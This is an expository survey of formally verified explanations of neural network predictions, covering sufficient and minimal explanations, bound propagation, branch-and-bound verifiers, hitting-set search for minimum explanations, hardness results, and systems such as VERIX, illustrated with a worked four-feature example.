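# Computing formally verified explanations of neural networks at scale: exactness, runtime and the size of the verified region

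## What a verified explanation certifies

A verified explanation of a neural network's prediction is a set of input features together with a proof that, as long as these features keep their actual values, no change to the other features within a stated range can alter the prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, so the explanation is a mask over the image. Computing such explanations is part of formal explainable AI, which uses tools from software verification to explain a trained network's predictions.

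The proof matters where people act on explanations. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a skin-disease model whose explanation cites only a patient's lesions, although patients with similar lesions but different skin tones receive different diagnoses. The explanation is wrong and hides a bias. A proof rules out such errors within the range it covers, but one explanation can take hundreds of calls to a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, and in the worst case a single call takes time exponential in the size of the network. Methods differ mainly in how they reduce this time and what they give up to do so.

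### Sufficient explanations

A classifier takes an input x with d numerical features, computes a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of that class minus the highest logit among the others. If the margin stays above zero throughout a region, the prediction is the same at every input in it.

Most of the networks in this literature alternate linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), leaving positive inputs unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. A network with thousands of ReLUs is hard to verify because each can be in either of two modes, and the combination of modes determines which linear function the network computes at a given input.

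Let S be a set of features, and let the perturbation radius ε be the furthest that any feature outside S may move from its actual value. Then S is a sufficient explanation of the prediction at x if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i.

Features in S are fixed, while the others are free to change all at once, by any amount up to ε. Once the proof succeeds, the inputs x′ that meet these two conditions make up the verified region. This region contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot check them all.

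Papers use different names for the same object. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "sufficient explanation", and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) calls it a "robust explanation". *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) uses "distance-restricted weak abductive explanation", and drops the word "weak" when no feature can be removed.

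Take an input with four features and a margin of 1.0, and suppose that moving feature i by δᵢ changes the margin to

1.0 − 6δ₁ + 5δ₂ − 3δ₃ + 1.5δ₄.

At ε = 0.1, freeing feature 1 can lower the margin by up to 0.6, feature 2 by up to 0.5, feature 3 by up to 0.3 and feature 4 by up to 0.15. These maximum reductions can all occur at the same input, so they add. Freeing features 2, 3 and 4 can lower the margin by 0.95, which leaves 0.05, so the predicted class does not change and the set {1} is a sufficient explanation. Freeing all four features can lower the margin by 1.55, which is more than the full margin of 1.

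In a real image, the fixed features may not be the ones a person would point to. Wu and colleagues' explanation for a handwritten 2 covers the white stroke and some of the black background. Certain background pixels have to stay black because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

The better-known explanation methods come with no such proof. Anchors samples variations of the input and looks for a subset of features that nearly always preserves the prediction. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and give each feature a weight. These weights can mislead. In an example from *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), LIME and SHAP both give weight to Relationship, a feature irrelevant to the prediction, and fail to identify Education as the most important feature.

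Subsets are easier to check, because each one is either sufficient or not. Bassan and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three datasets and found the Anchors subsets sufficient for 25% of MNIST digits, 17% of German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. However, Anchors took about half a second per digit, while their verified method took two minutes. Wu and colleagues replaced the background around an Anchors explanation of a "keep right" sign, and the network then classified the image as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Replacing the background changes the image much more than the small ε of a typical proof, so this result is weaker evidence of how the two kinds of method compare than the sufficiency rates are. Heuristic subsets that are sufficient also tend to be too big. According to *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), most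 of the correct explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors contained features that a formal method could remove.

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets, using two standards of smallness. A minimal explanation is a sufficient one from which no single feature can be removed. A minimum explanation has the fewest features of any sufficient explanation. In the example at ε = 0.1, {2, 4} is sufficient because freeing features 1 and 3 can lower the score by at most 0.9. It is also minimal, because freeing feature 4 as well would raise the possible drop to 1.05, and freeing feature 2 instead would raise it to 1.4, either of which is enough to change the prediction. But {1} is sufficient on its own, so {2, 4} is not minimum. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a three-feature classifier with the same pattern, where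 {2, 3} is minimal and {1} is minimum. Algorithms for large networks mostly settle for minimal explanations, because finding a minimum one means comparing many candidate sets, which Wu and colleagues judge often too computationally demanding for large models and high-dimensional inputs.

The explanations {1} and {2, 4} are both correct, although they have no feature in common. Feature 1 has the largest influence of the four, but a person who saw only {2, 4} might conclude that it has none. A feature being free means only that the fixed features leave enough margin that the free ones cannot change the prediction. Papers often call free features "irrelevant" or "invariant", which can wrongly suggest that they have no influence.

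### How a verifier answers one query

To check whether S is sufficient, an algorithm passes the network, the input, the free features and ε to a verifier. The verifier either proves that the prediction is constant over the region, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that receives a different class), or stops without a verdict, which counts as "unknown". Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of the first two results, but an incomplete one may return "unknown" however long it runs.

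Bound propagation, the fast part of the work, computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Bassan and colleagues illustrate its simplest form, which uses plain intervals, on a toy network whose three inputs have the values 0, 1 and 1. If features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 ranges from 0 to 1, a hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 lies between 3 and 5. Propagating such intervals to the outputs gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The lower bound for class 2 exceeds the upper bound for class 1, so {2, 3} is sufficient for the prediction of class 2.

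The intervals guarantee a margin of 46 − 22 = 24, but the true margin never falls below 31. Both scores rise together as feature 1 rises, from 15 and 46 to 22 and 55, and bounding each score separately loses that connection. The loss does no harm here because 24 is still positive. In a deep network, such losses accumulate until the guaranteed margin is negative even where the true margin is well above zero.

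Linear bound propagation keeps more of the connection by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of two constants. A ReLU is already linear over the region if its input z is known to be all positive or all negative there. The difficult ReLUs are the unstable ones, where z may range from a negative value l to a positive value u. CROWN, the method most later tools build on, encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Beta-CROWN*). The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower one is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line has height 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the true curve the relaxation error.

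CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input to compute a single linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. The function's lowest value over a box is its value at x minus the sum, over the free features, of ε times the size of each feature's coefficient. The amounts subtracted for each feature in the four-feature example have exactly this form. For a real network, they are upper limits on how much changing the features can reduce the margin, and these limits are often loose.

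If the resulting lower bound is positive, the proof is done. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be positive or negative. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z < 0. The chosen ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error vanishes and the bounds tighten. If a case's lower bound is still negative, the verifier splits that case again on another ReLU. Splitting the input range would also work in principle, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes that as inefficient when the input has many dimensions. The method is complete because the network is linear in each remaining case once every unstable ReLU has a known sign. However, 20 unstable ReLUs can produce over a million cases, and the underlying problem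 is NP-complete for networks of this kind.

Bounds can prove that an explanation is sufficient but can't disprove it, so the verifier also runs an attack that starts from a point in the region and follows the gradient towards a smaller margin. De Palma and colleagues use a fast ten-step attack before any splitting and slower searches during splitting. A single misclassified input disproves sufficiency and ends the query, but an attack can miss such inputs, so its failure doesn't prove sufficiency.

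Verifiers have become much faster. Wang and colleagues included the sign constraints of split ReLUs in bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors, and cut verification time by up to three orders of magnitude compared with branch and bound on linear-programming solvers. The successor to their tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But the same report also includes a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries ended without an answer, including 14.33% of those about one wide network.

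Every practical verifier has such a time limit, so a verifier that is complete on paper is incomplete in use. "Unknown" then means that time ran out, or that the bounds were too loose, and it is no evidence that a counterexample exists. Explanation algorithms still have to do something with the feature in question, and the safe choice is to keep it fixed. On large networks this choice can fill the whole explanation. De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations for three MNIST digits on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. The average explanation held 452 of the 784 pixels and took four hours. Not one of those pixels had a counterexample to justify its place. (Their remedy, the verifier-optimal explanation, reports undecided features separately.)

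A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen competing tools. α,β-CROWN had one, while NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so the class it assigns to an input very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs it. In the longer term, the competition's organisers would like to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

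### The deletion algorithm

A verifier checks one set of fixed features at a time. To find a small set, the standard procedure starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in some traversal order. For each feature, it calls the verifier once to check whether the prediction stays constant when that feature and all the features freed so far vary together. The procedure frees the feature if the verifier proves this and otherwise keeps it fixed, and it never revisits the decision. After d calls, one for each of the d features, the features still fixed form the explanation.

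The guarantee is that the prediction stays the same even when all the free features move together. In the example, moving any one feature alone lowers the margin by less than 1.0, so testing the four separately would free them all, and the resulting explanation would be wrong because moving all four together can change the prediction. The deletion algorithm avoids this error by testing each feature while also letting the features it has already freed move.

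At ε = 0.1, taking the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, feature 1 becomes free and brings the total to 0.6. Feature 2 would raise the total to 1.1, so it stays fixed. Feature 3 becomes free and raises the total to 0.9. Feature 4 would raise it to 1.05, so it stays fixed, and the explanation is {2, 4}. In the reverse order, features 4, 3 and 2 become free as the total rises to 0.15, 0.45 and then 0.95. Only feature 1 stays fixed, so the explanation is {1}.

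Wu and colleagues prove that the explanation is sufficient if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false proof. If the verifier is also complete, the explanation is minimal after a single pass, because the set of freed features only grows. When a feature fails its test, the verifier finds a counterexample that changes only this feature and features freed earlier. Freeing more features later cannot rule out that counterexample, since they can keep their original values.

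The table adds three variations to the two runs above. Costs scale with ε in this example. The last row uses a verifier whose bounds overstate every cost by 20%.

| ε | Verifier | Order | Free features (true total cost) | Explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exact | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 (0.90) | {2, 4} | minimal |
| 0.1 | exact | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4 (0.95) | {1} | minimum |
| 0.05 | exact | either | all (0.775) | empty | minimum |
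| 0.2 | exact | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4 (0.90) | {1, 2} | minimum |
| 0.1 | 20% too high | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4 (0.45) | {1, 2} | sufficient, not minimal |

### Exactness, runtime and the verified region

The overstating verifier computes effects of 0.72, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.18 for freeing features 1 to 4. After freeing features 4 and 3, it computes a total of 1.14 for freeing feature 2 as well, so it keeps feature 2 fixed, although the true total is 0.95. The resulting explanation {1, 2} is sound, because a verifier that overstates the effects never frees a feature it should not, but it includes feature 2 unnecessarily.

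In this literature, an explanation is exact only if it has been proved minimal; being minimal is not enough. When the same cautious verifier processes the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns {2, 3}. This set is minimal, since the true cost of freeing feature 3 as well is 1.05. The verifier cannot prove this because it kept features 2 and 3 on the basis of bounds, without finding counterexamples.

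On real networks, using bound propagation alone instead of a complete verifier can make explanations much larger. When Wu and colleagues ran their algorithm both ways on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 180.6 pixels with the complete verifier to 330.8 with bound propagation, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. If the aim is a small explanation, the time saved does not justify the increase in size. On traffic signs, where they used a tenth of the radius, the sizes were 357.0 and 385.2 pixels and the times were almost equal. Few ReLUs are unstable over a small region, so bound propagation answers most queries as well as a full search would.

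Runtime is the number of calls multiplied by the average time per call. Deletion needs 784 calls for an MNIST digit, whatever the network. With the 300-second limit that Wu and colleagues set, the worst case for one digit is about 65 hours, but their average was 175 seconds because many calls are easy. An algorithm can save time by settling several features in one call or by making each call faster, though faster calls usually reduce exactness. Later calls are probably harder than early ones, because deletion keeps freeing features until little margin is left, which is when slightly loose bounds matter most.

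The size of the verified region can mean three things, and papers do not always distinguish them. One is the radius, ε. A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee for each free feature but usually requires more features in the explanation, as the table shows for the step from ε = 0.1 to 0.2. A smaller ε can leave the explanation empty. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could be free at ε = 1%. The network is robust there, so the empty explanation is correct, but it does not show which pixels matter. They recommend choosing a larger ε in that case.

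The size of the region can also mean the number of free features, which is d minus the size of the explanation. At a fixed radius, removing a feature from an explanation always enlarges the region. Every input that agrees with x on features 1 and 2 also agrees with it on feature 1, so the region of {1, 2} lies inside the region of {1}. In the example, the smaller explanation turns a square of side 0.2, in features 3 and 4, into a cube of the same side. Searching for short explanations is therefore also a search for stronger guarantees. The comparison is less clear when neither explanation contains the other. The region of {1} has three dimensions and that of {2, 4} has two, but the region of {2, 4} includes changes to feature 1, which {1} holds fixed. The number of free features is not a valid comparison across different radii, because a guarantee for four features that can move by 0.05 covers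 different changes from a guarantee for two features that can move by 0.2.

Finally, verified regions can differ in shape. The definition above lets every free feature move by up to ε at once, so the region is a box. Wu and colleagues also allow regions that limit the total movement (the ℓ₁ norm) or the straight-line distance from x (the ℓ₂ norm). With ε = 0.1 in the four-feature example, the worst loss is 0.6 under the ℓ₁ limit and 0.85 under the ℓ₂ limit. Both are below the margin of 1.0, so no feature needs to be fixed, whereas the box with the same network, input and radius required at least one fixed feature. A box can also have unequal sides. The explanation {1} leaves 0.05 of the margin unused, which is enough to let feature 1 move by 0.008 while the others keep their full range of 0.1. The resulting region contains the one that {1} certifies, but the definition above excludes it because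 each feature must be either fixed or free to move the full 0.1.

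## Exact solvers on small networks and the move to bounded perturbations (2018–2021)

Explanations with proofs began with classifiers much simpler than neural networks. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a few discrete features and answer "yes" when it passes a threshold. The paper borrowed the prime implicant from logic. This is a set of variable values that makes a formula true whatever the other variables are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal explanation without a perturbation radius, because each free feature may take any value.

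One of their examples decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four is admitted, and the decision has three explanations. The first is experience and grades. The other two each combine the first application and the exam with either experience or grades. All three are minimal, but only the first, with two features, is minimum.

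To find such sets, Shih and colleagues compile the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one feature and each path ends in "yes" or "no". Paths share a node when the rest of the decision is the same, which keeps the graph small. Existing algorithms can then extract the prime implicants from the diagram. A classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes compiled into a diagram of 630 nodes, and explaining one decision took about 0.02 seconds. The decision for one Republican had 30 explanations. The shortest fixes nine votes, and the proof covers all 128 combinations of the other seven.

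Building the diagram is the slow step. Shih and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for the simplest Bayesian classifiers, and their upper bound of roughly 2^(n/2) nodes for n yes-or-no features is too large to be useful for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Researchers still pursue compilation for Bayesian classifiers, most recently in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), but work on neural networks took a different approach.

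### Writing a network as constraints

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) wrote the network as a list of constraints instead of compiling it, and asked a general-purpose solver one question at a time. They tried mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers, which handle linear constraints over real and whole numbers, and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle logical formulas that contain arithmetic.

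A ReLU isn't linear, so it needs an encoding. Let its input be w·x + b and its output y. The encoding adds a second number s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

w·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

Here y holds the positive part of the input and s the negative part. Suppose the input is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. At x = (2, 1) it equals 2, so z = 0, y = 2 and s = 0. At x = (0, 1) it equals −2, so z = 1, y = 0 and s = 2. Without the switch z, y = 5 and s = 3 would also satisfy the first line at (2, 1), so the solver could use outputs that the network never produces.

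To test a set of features, the algorithm fixes them at their actual values, adds the constraint that the prediction is different, and runs a solver. If no solution exists, the set is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues use this test in the deletion algorithm to find minimal explanations.

The switches make the questions hard because a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible switch settings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their verifier extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to split on a ReLU only when necessary. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of this and other faster verifiers but did not test them, because their own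 procedure relies on adding and removing constraints efficiently between questions.

### Searching for a minimum explanation

Deletion can miss the minimum, as it did in the four-feature example when it returned {2, 4} instead of {1}. For minimum explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues adapted a method from Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*. (Abduction is the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, hence the name "abductive explanation".)

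Every counterexample changes some set of features. A sufficient explanation must fix at least one of them, since otherwise the counterexample would lie inside its region. The search collects these sets and picks a smallest set of features that contains at least one member of each, a minimum hitting set. The solver then checks whether this candidate is sufficient. If not, it returns a new counterexample, whose changed features join the collection. The first candidate to pass is a minimum explanation, because every sufficient explanation includes a feature from every collected set and no smaller set of features does.

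In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, the first candidate is the empty set. Moving all four features lowers the margin by 1.55, so the search adds {1, 2, 3, 4} to the collection. Any single feature hits this set, so the next candidate might be {4}. Moving features 1 and 2 then lowers the margin by 1.1, so the search adds {1, 2}. The next candidate might be {2}, but moving features 1, 3 and 4 lowers the margin by 1.05, so the search adds {1, 3, 4}. Only feature 1 belongs to all three sets, so the search tries {1}, which passes. This took four questions, as many as deletion, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

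Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. The table gives averages per prediction for the MILP solver, which mostly outperformed the SMT solvers.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal: size | Minimal: seconds | Minimum: size | Minimum: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
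| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 | 6.44 | 0.67 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | not finished |

On the nine datasets where both algorithms finished, minimal explanations contained 58% of the features on average and minimum ones 53%. Ignatiev and colleagues call the advantage of minimum explanations questionable given the extra time, and these numbers support that view. The three unfinished datasets are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 1,800-second limit applied to a whole dataset of up to 691 samples. A failure to finish can therefore mean an average of only a few seconds per prediction.

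Ignatiev and colleagues also ran their method on the Republican voting record that Shih and colleagues had explained. The explanations for four separately trained networks contained three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian classifier, and Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the two studies used different classifiers as well as different methods, and a network that relies on only three votes will have a three-vote explanation even if those votes are a poor basis for the decision.

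Images were much harder. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 3, a minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and included 64% of the pixels, or about 500 of 784. The SMT solvers could not explain any digit within an hour, and no solver found a minimum explanation in that time.

### What the hardness results prove

Katz and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. In a robustness query, such an input is a counterexample. They claim that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time and can also translate every other problem in NP into this one in polynomial time.

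For the second part they translate 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true when each clause offers three alternatives. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes the truth of a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to be n. Any input that meets this constraint is an assignment that makes every clause true, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

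*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the proof. The first is in the step that forces each real-valued input x to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) with a tiny ε and require a result between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring exactly ε would work, since among inputs from 0 to 1 only the two endpoints give that value. The second gap is that checking a solution is fast only if its numbers aren't too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange let the solution state which mode each ReLU is in, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time.

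Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

An explanation is sufficient only if no counterexample exists, so checking one is the complement of this problem. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove two results for ReLU networks with binary inputs and a binary output, where free features may take either value. Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Deciding whether any sufficient set of at most k features exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that could be solved in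 NP with a device that answers NP questions instantly. This second problem combines a search over sets of features with a check that the prediction stays the same for all values of the other features. Finding a minimal explanation avoids the search over sets, because deleting features one at a time needs only one check per feature.

Barceló and colleagues show that both problems can be solved in polynomial time for a linear classifier. A solver only needs to rank the features by how much they can lower the score and fix the top k. The four-feature example is linear, so it is easy to see that {1} is minimum. With hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so no such ranking works in general.

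These theorems rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved this. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), researchers have considered this a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports an Oxford researcher's view that P versus NP itself still needs new methods. If P = NP, there would be polynomial-time algorithms for minimum explanations too. The claim that minimum explanations are strictly harder than verification needs the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists also believe.

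These theorems all concern the worst case and do not determine how long a verifier needs for a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs never needed a split in practice. The results of Barceló and colleagues also do not directly cover real-valued pixels that move by at most ε.

### Why images needed a radius

The 500-pixel MNIST explanations are already minimal, so faster solvers would not have made them much smaller. They are large because a free pixel may take any value. The shape of a 1 often lies inside that of a 3, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, so someone can draw a 3 around the 1 unless the explanation fixes enough of the background.

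The solver searches every possible pattern in the free pixels, and most of these are noise that never appears in scanned digits or training data. If the network misclassifies even one such pattern when a pixel is freed, that pixel has to stay in the explanation. The same happens in the four-feature example at ε = 1, where the possible losses are 6, 5, 3 and 1.5. Each is larger than the margin of 1.0, so all four features have to stay fixed.

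In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with text. Their networks classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative, and the features are words. Each word enters the network as an embedding, a short list of numbers that gives its position in a space where words with similar roles lie close together. They argue that if a free word could become any point in this space, most explanations would consist of the whole text. For one ten-word review, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation was the whole text even with perturbations limited to ε = 0.1.

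They address this by letting each free word move only within a neighbourhood of its embedding. This neighbourhood is either a ball of radius ε or, in most of their experiments, the smallest box around the k words closest to the original. A proof over the box covers all k replacements. The box also contains points that belong to no word, so a counterexample may correspond to no real sentence and still lengthen the explanation.

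La Malfa and colleagues look for minimum explanations, or more generally for those with the lowest total weight when some words are weighted more heavily than others. They use two algorithms, with Marabou and Neurify as the verifiers. One is the hitting-set search, and the other looks for the largest set of words that can be free together. For each word, the second algorithm explores the cases where the word is free and where it is fixed, and it abandons a branch if freeing every remaining word could not improve on the best set found so far.

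The plain hitting-set search often failed to finish, so the researchers added adversarial attacks. Before returning to the verifier, the search looks for many misclassified inputs that differ from the original in as few words as possible. These take little compute to find, and small sets of changed words narrow the candidates quickly. In the four-feature example, if the first counterexample had changed only features 1 and 2, the search would have skipped its useless attempt with {4}. For the tweet "this one is baaaaad movie!", the plain search ran into the two-hour limit, while the version with attacks took 79 seconds and the branching algorithm took 0.8 seconds. On another tweet, the attacks brought the hitting-set search down to 159 seconds while branching took 931, so neither algorithm is consistently faster.

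The networks were still small fully connected and convolutional models, with up to six layers, 20,000 parameters and inputs of at most 100 words. La Malfa and colleagues represented each word with only five numbers, partly to keep the proofs feasible, and test accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. As the radius ε increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the typical time rose from 8 to 2,540 seconds for the branching algorithm and from 64 to 3,563 seconds for the hitting-set search, with a spread almost as large as these times. The typical explanation grew from 5 to 7.5 words.

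Explanations could prove unreliable even within small neighbourhoods. Anchors, the sampling method, estimated that its explanations for fully connected networks preserved the prediction in 99.6% of cases on one set of film reviews. Yet only 12.5% of them were sufficient when each free word could move within the box around its 15 nearest neighbours. None were sufficient for convolutional networks when the box covered 25 neighbours. La Malfa and colleagues' method can repair such an explanation by keeping its words and adding the fewest others that make it sufficient. It can also exclude chosen words from an explanation. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", every sufficient explanation at ε = 0.05 includes the name, which proves that a small change to the name alone can flip the predicted sentiment.

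The remedy narrows the original guarantee. The nine votes of Shih and colleagues settle the classification whatever the other seven are, but a proof for the 25 nearest words does not cover the 26th. The guarantee also depends on which words count as neighbours. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which pulls words of the same sentiment together, so the neighbours of "good" are probably other words of praise. Replacing a free "good" with "great" may then be safe, while replacing it with "awful" would change the prediction. Wu and colleagues applied the bounded definition to images in VERIX, with the same limit: a free pixel may turn slightly darker or lighter, but the proof does not cover a change from black to white.

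## Choosing the order of features and testing them in batches (2022–2024)

Limiting each free pixel to a change of at most ε turned checking an explanation into an ordinary robustness query with the other pixels fixed. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, formalizes this connection. It shows that any robustness tool can compute minimal explanations if it lets the user fix feature values, reports only genuine counterexamples and finds one whenever one exists.

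The paper also proves that explanations within a radius have the same hitting-set structure as those with no radius. A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features, by at most ε, can change the prediction. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, the minimal contrastive sets are {1, 2}, which can lower the margin by 1.1, and {1, 3, 4}, which can lower it by 1.05. The minimal sets that hit both are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so these are the prediction's only minimal explanations.

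Huang and Marques-Silva ran deletion with the verifier Marabou on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. These networks have over ten times as many ReLUs as earlier methods for formal explanation could handle, but only five input features. Each explanation therefore took five verifier calls, and at ε = 0.1 the time per explanation ranged from about two seconds to more than four and a half hours. Each call had a limit of 4,800 seconds. At least one call timed out in 29 of the 135 explanations at ε = 0.1 and in 6 of the 135 at ε = 0.05, so those explanations have not been proved minimal.

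With five features there are few verifier calls to save, but an image needs hundreds, so researchers looked for better orders for testing pixels and for ways to test many of them in one call.

### An order based on sensitivity

VERIX, the system that Wu and colleagues built for images, runs deletion with Marabou after ranking the pixels. It replaces one pixel at a time, either with 0 or with its reverse (so that black becomes white), and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls:

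sensitivity(i) = score(x) − score(x with pixel i replaced)

The least sensitive pixels come first because freeing them is likely to use little of the margin. A random order increased the average explanation from 180.6 to 294.2 pixels on MNIST (ε = 5%), but only from 357.0 to 383.5 on traffic signs (ε = 0.5%). It was slightly faster, at 157 seconds per digit instead of 175, probably because freeing fewer pixels keeps the verifier calls easier.

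VERIX also returns a counterexample for each pixel that fails its test, without extra computation. For a handwritten 1, these counterexamples show which of the fixed pixels keep the network from predicting an 8, a 5 or a 2.

The networks were tiny. The digit network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons and was 92% accurate. The sign network had two convolutional layers without activation functions, followed by 20 ReLUs, and distinguished only the ten most common signs. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that uses a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. This network outputs a number, so the proof guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance.

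Runtime rose quickly with network size. At ε = 3%, explaining a digit took 161 seconds on a fully connected network with 20 ReLUs and 616 seconds on one with 60. On a small convolutional network, explaining a digit took 83 minutes, and explaining a traffic sign took 3.6 hours. For convolutional networks with 50,960 and 106,416 ReLUs, Wu and colleagues used only bound propagation, which took about half an hour for a digit and 2.4 hours for a sign. As on the small networks, explanations computed this way are not guaranteed to be minimal. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the complete verifier reached its 300-second limit in the other experiments, so some of those explanations may not be provably minimal either.

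### Lower bounds and bundles of pixels

A better order can shrink an explanation but does not show how close it is to the minimum size. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) bounds this gap. While one thread runs deletion, another looks for single features that can change the prediction when all others are fixed. Every explanation must contain these features, since leaving one free would allow the prediction to change. Their number is therefore a lower bound on the minimum size. The verifier calls that find them are fast because only one feature varies.

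The same thread then looks for pairs of features that can change the prediction together but not separately. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each pair. This gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation:

number of features that suffice alone + size of the smallest set that hits every pair

In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, no single feature can change the prediction and {1, 2} is the only pair that can, so the lower bound is 1. If deletion returns {2, 4}, the bound shows that this explanation is at most twice the minimum size. If deletion returns {1}, the bound proves that this explanation is minimum, so the hitting-set search is unnecessary.

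The results of these small tests also save calls in the deletion thread, which keeps a feature fixed without testing it if the feature can change the prediction alone or if the other member of its pair has been freed. Bassan and Katz similarly use counterexamples to save calls. After a failed test, they set the features that are already free to their values in the counterexample and check which other features can now change the prediction on their own. Those features must stay fixed. These checks are also fast because each varies only one feature.

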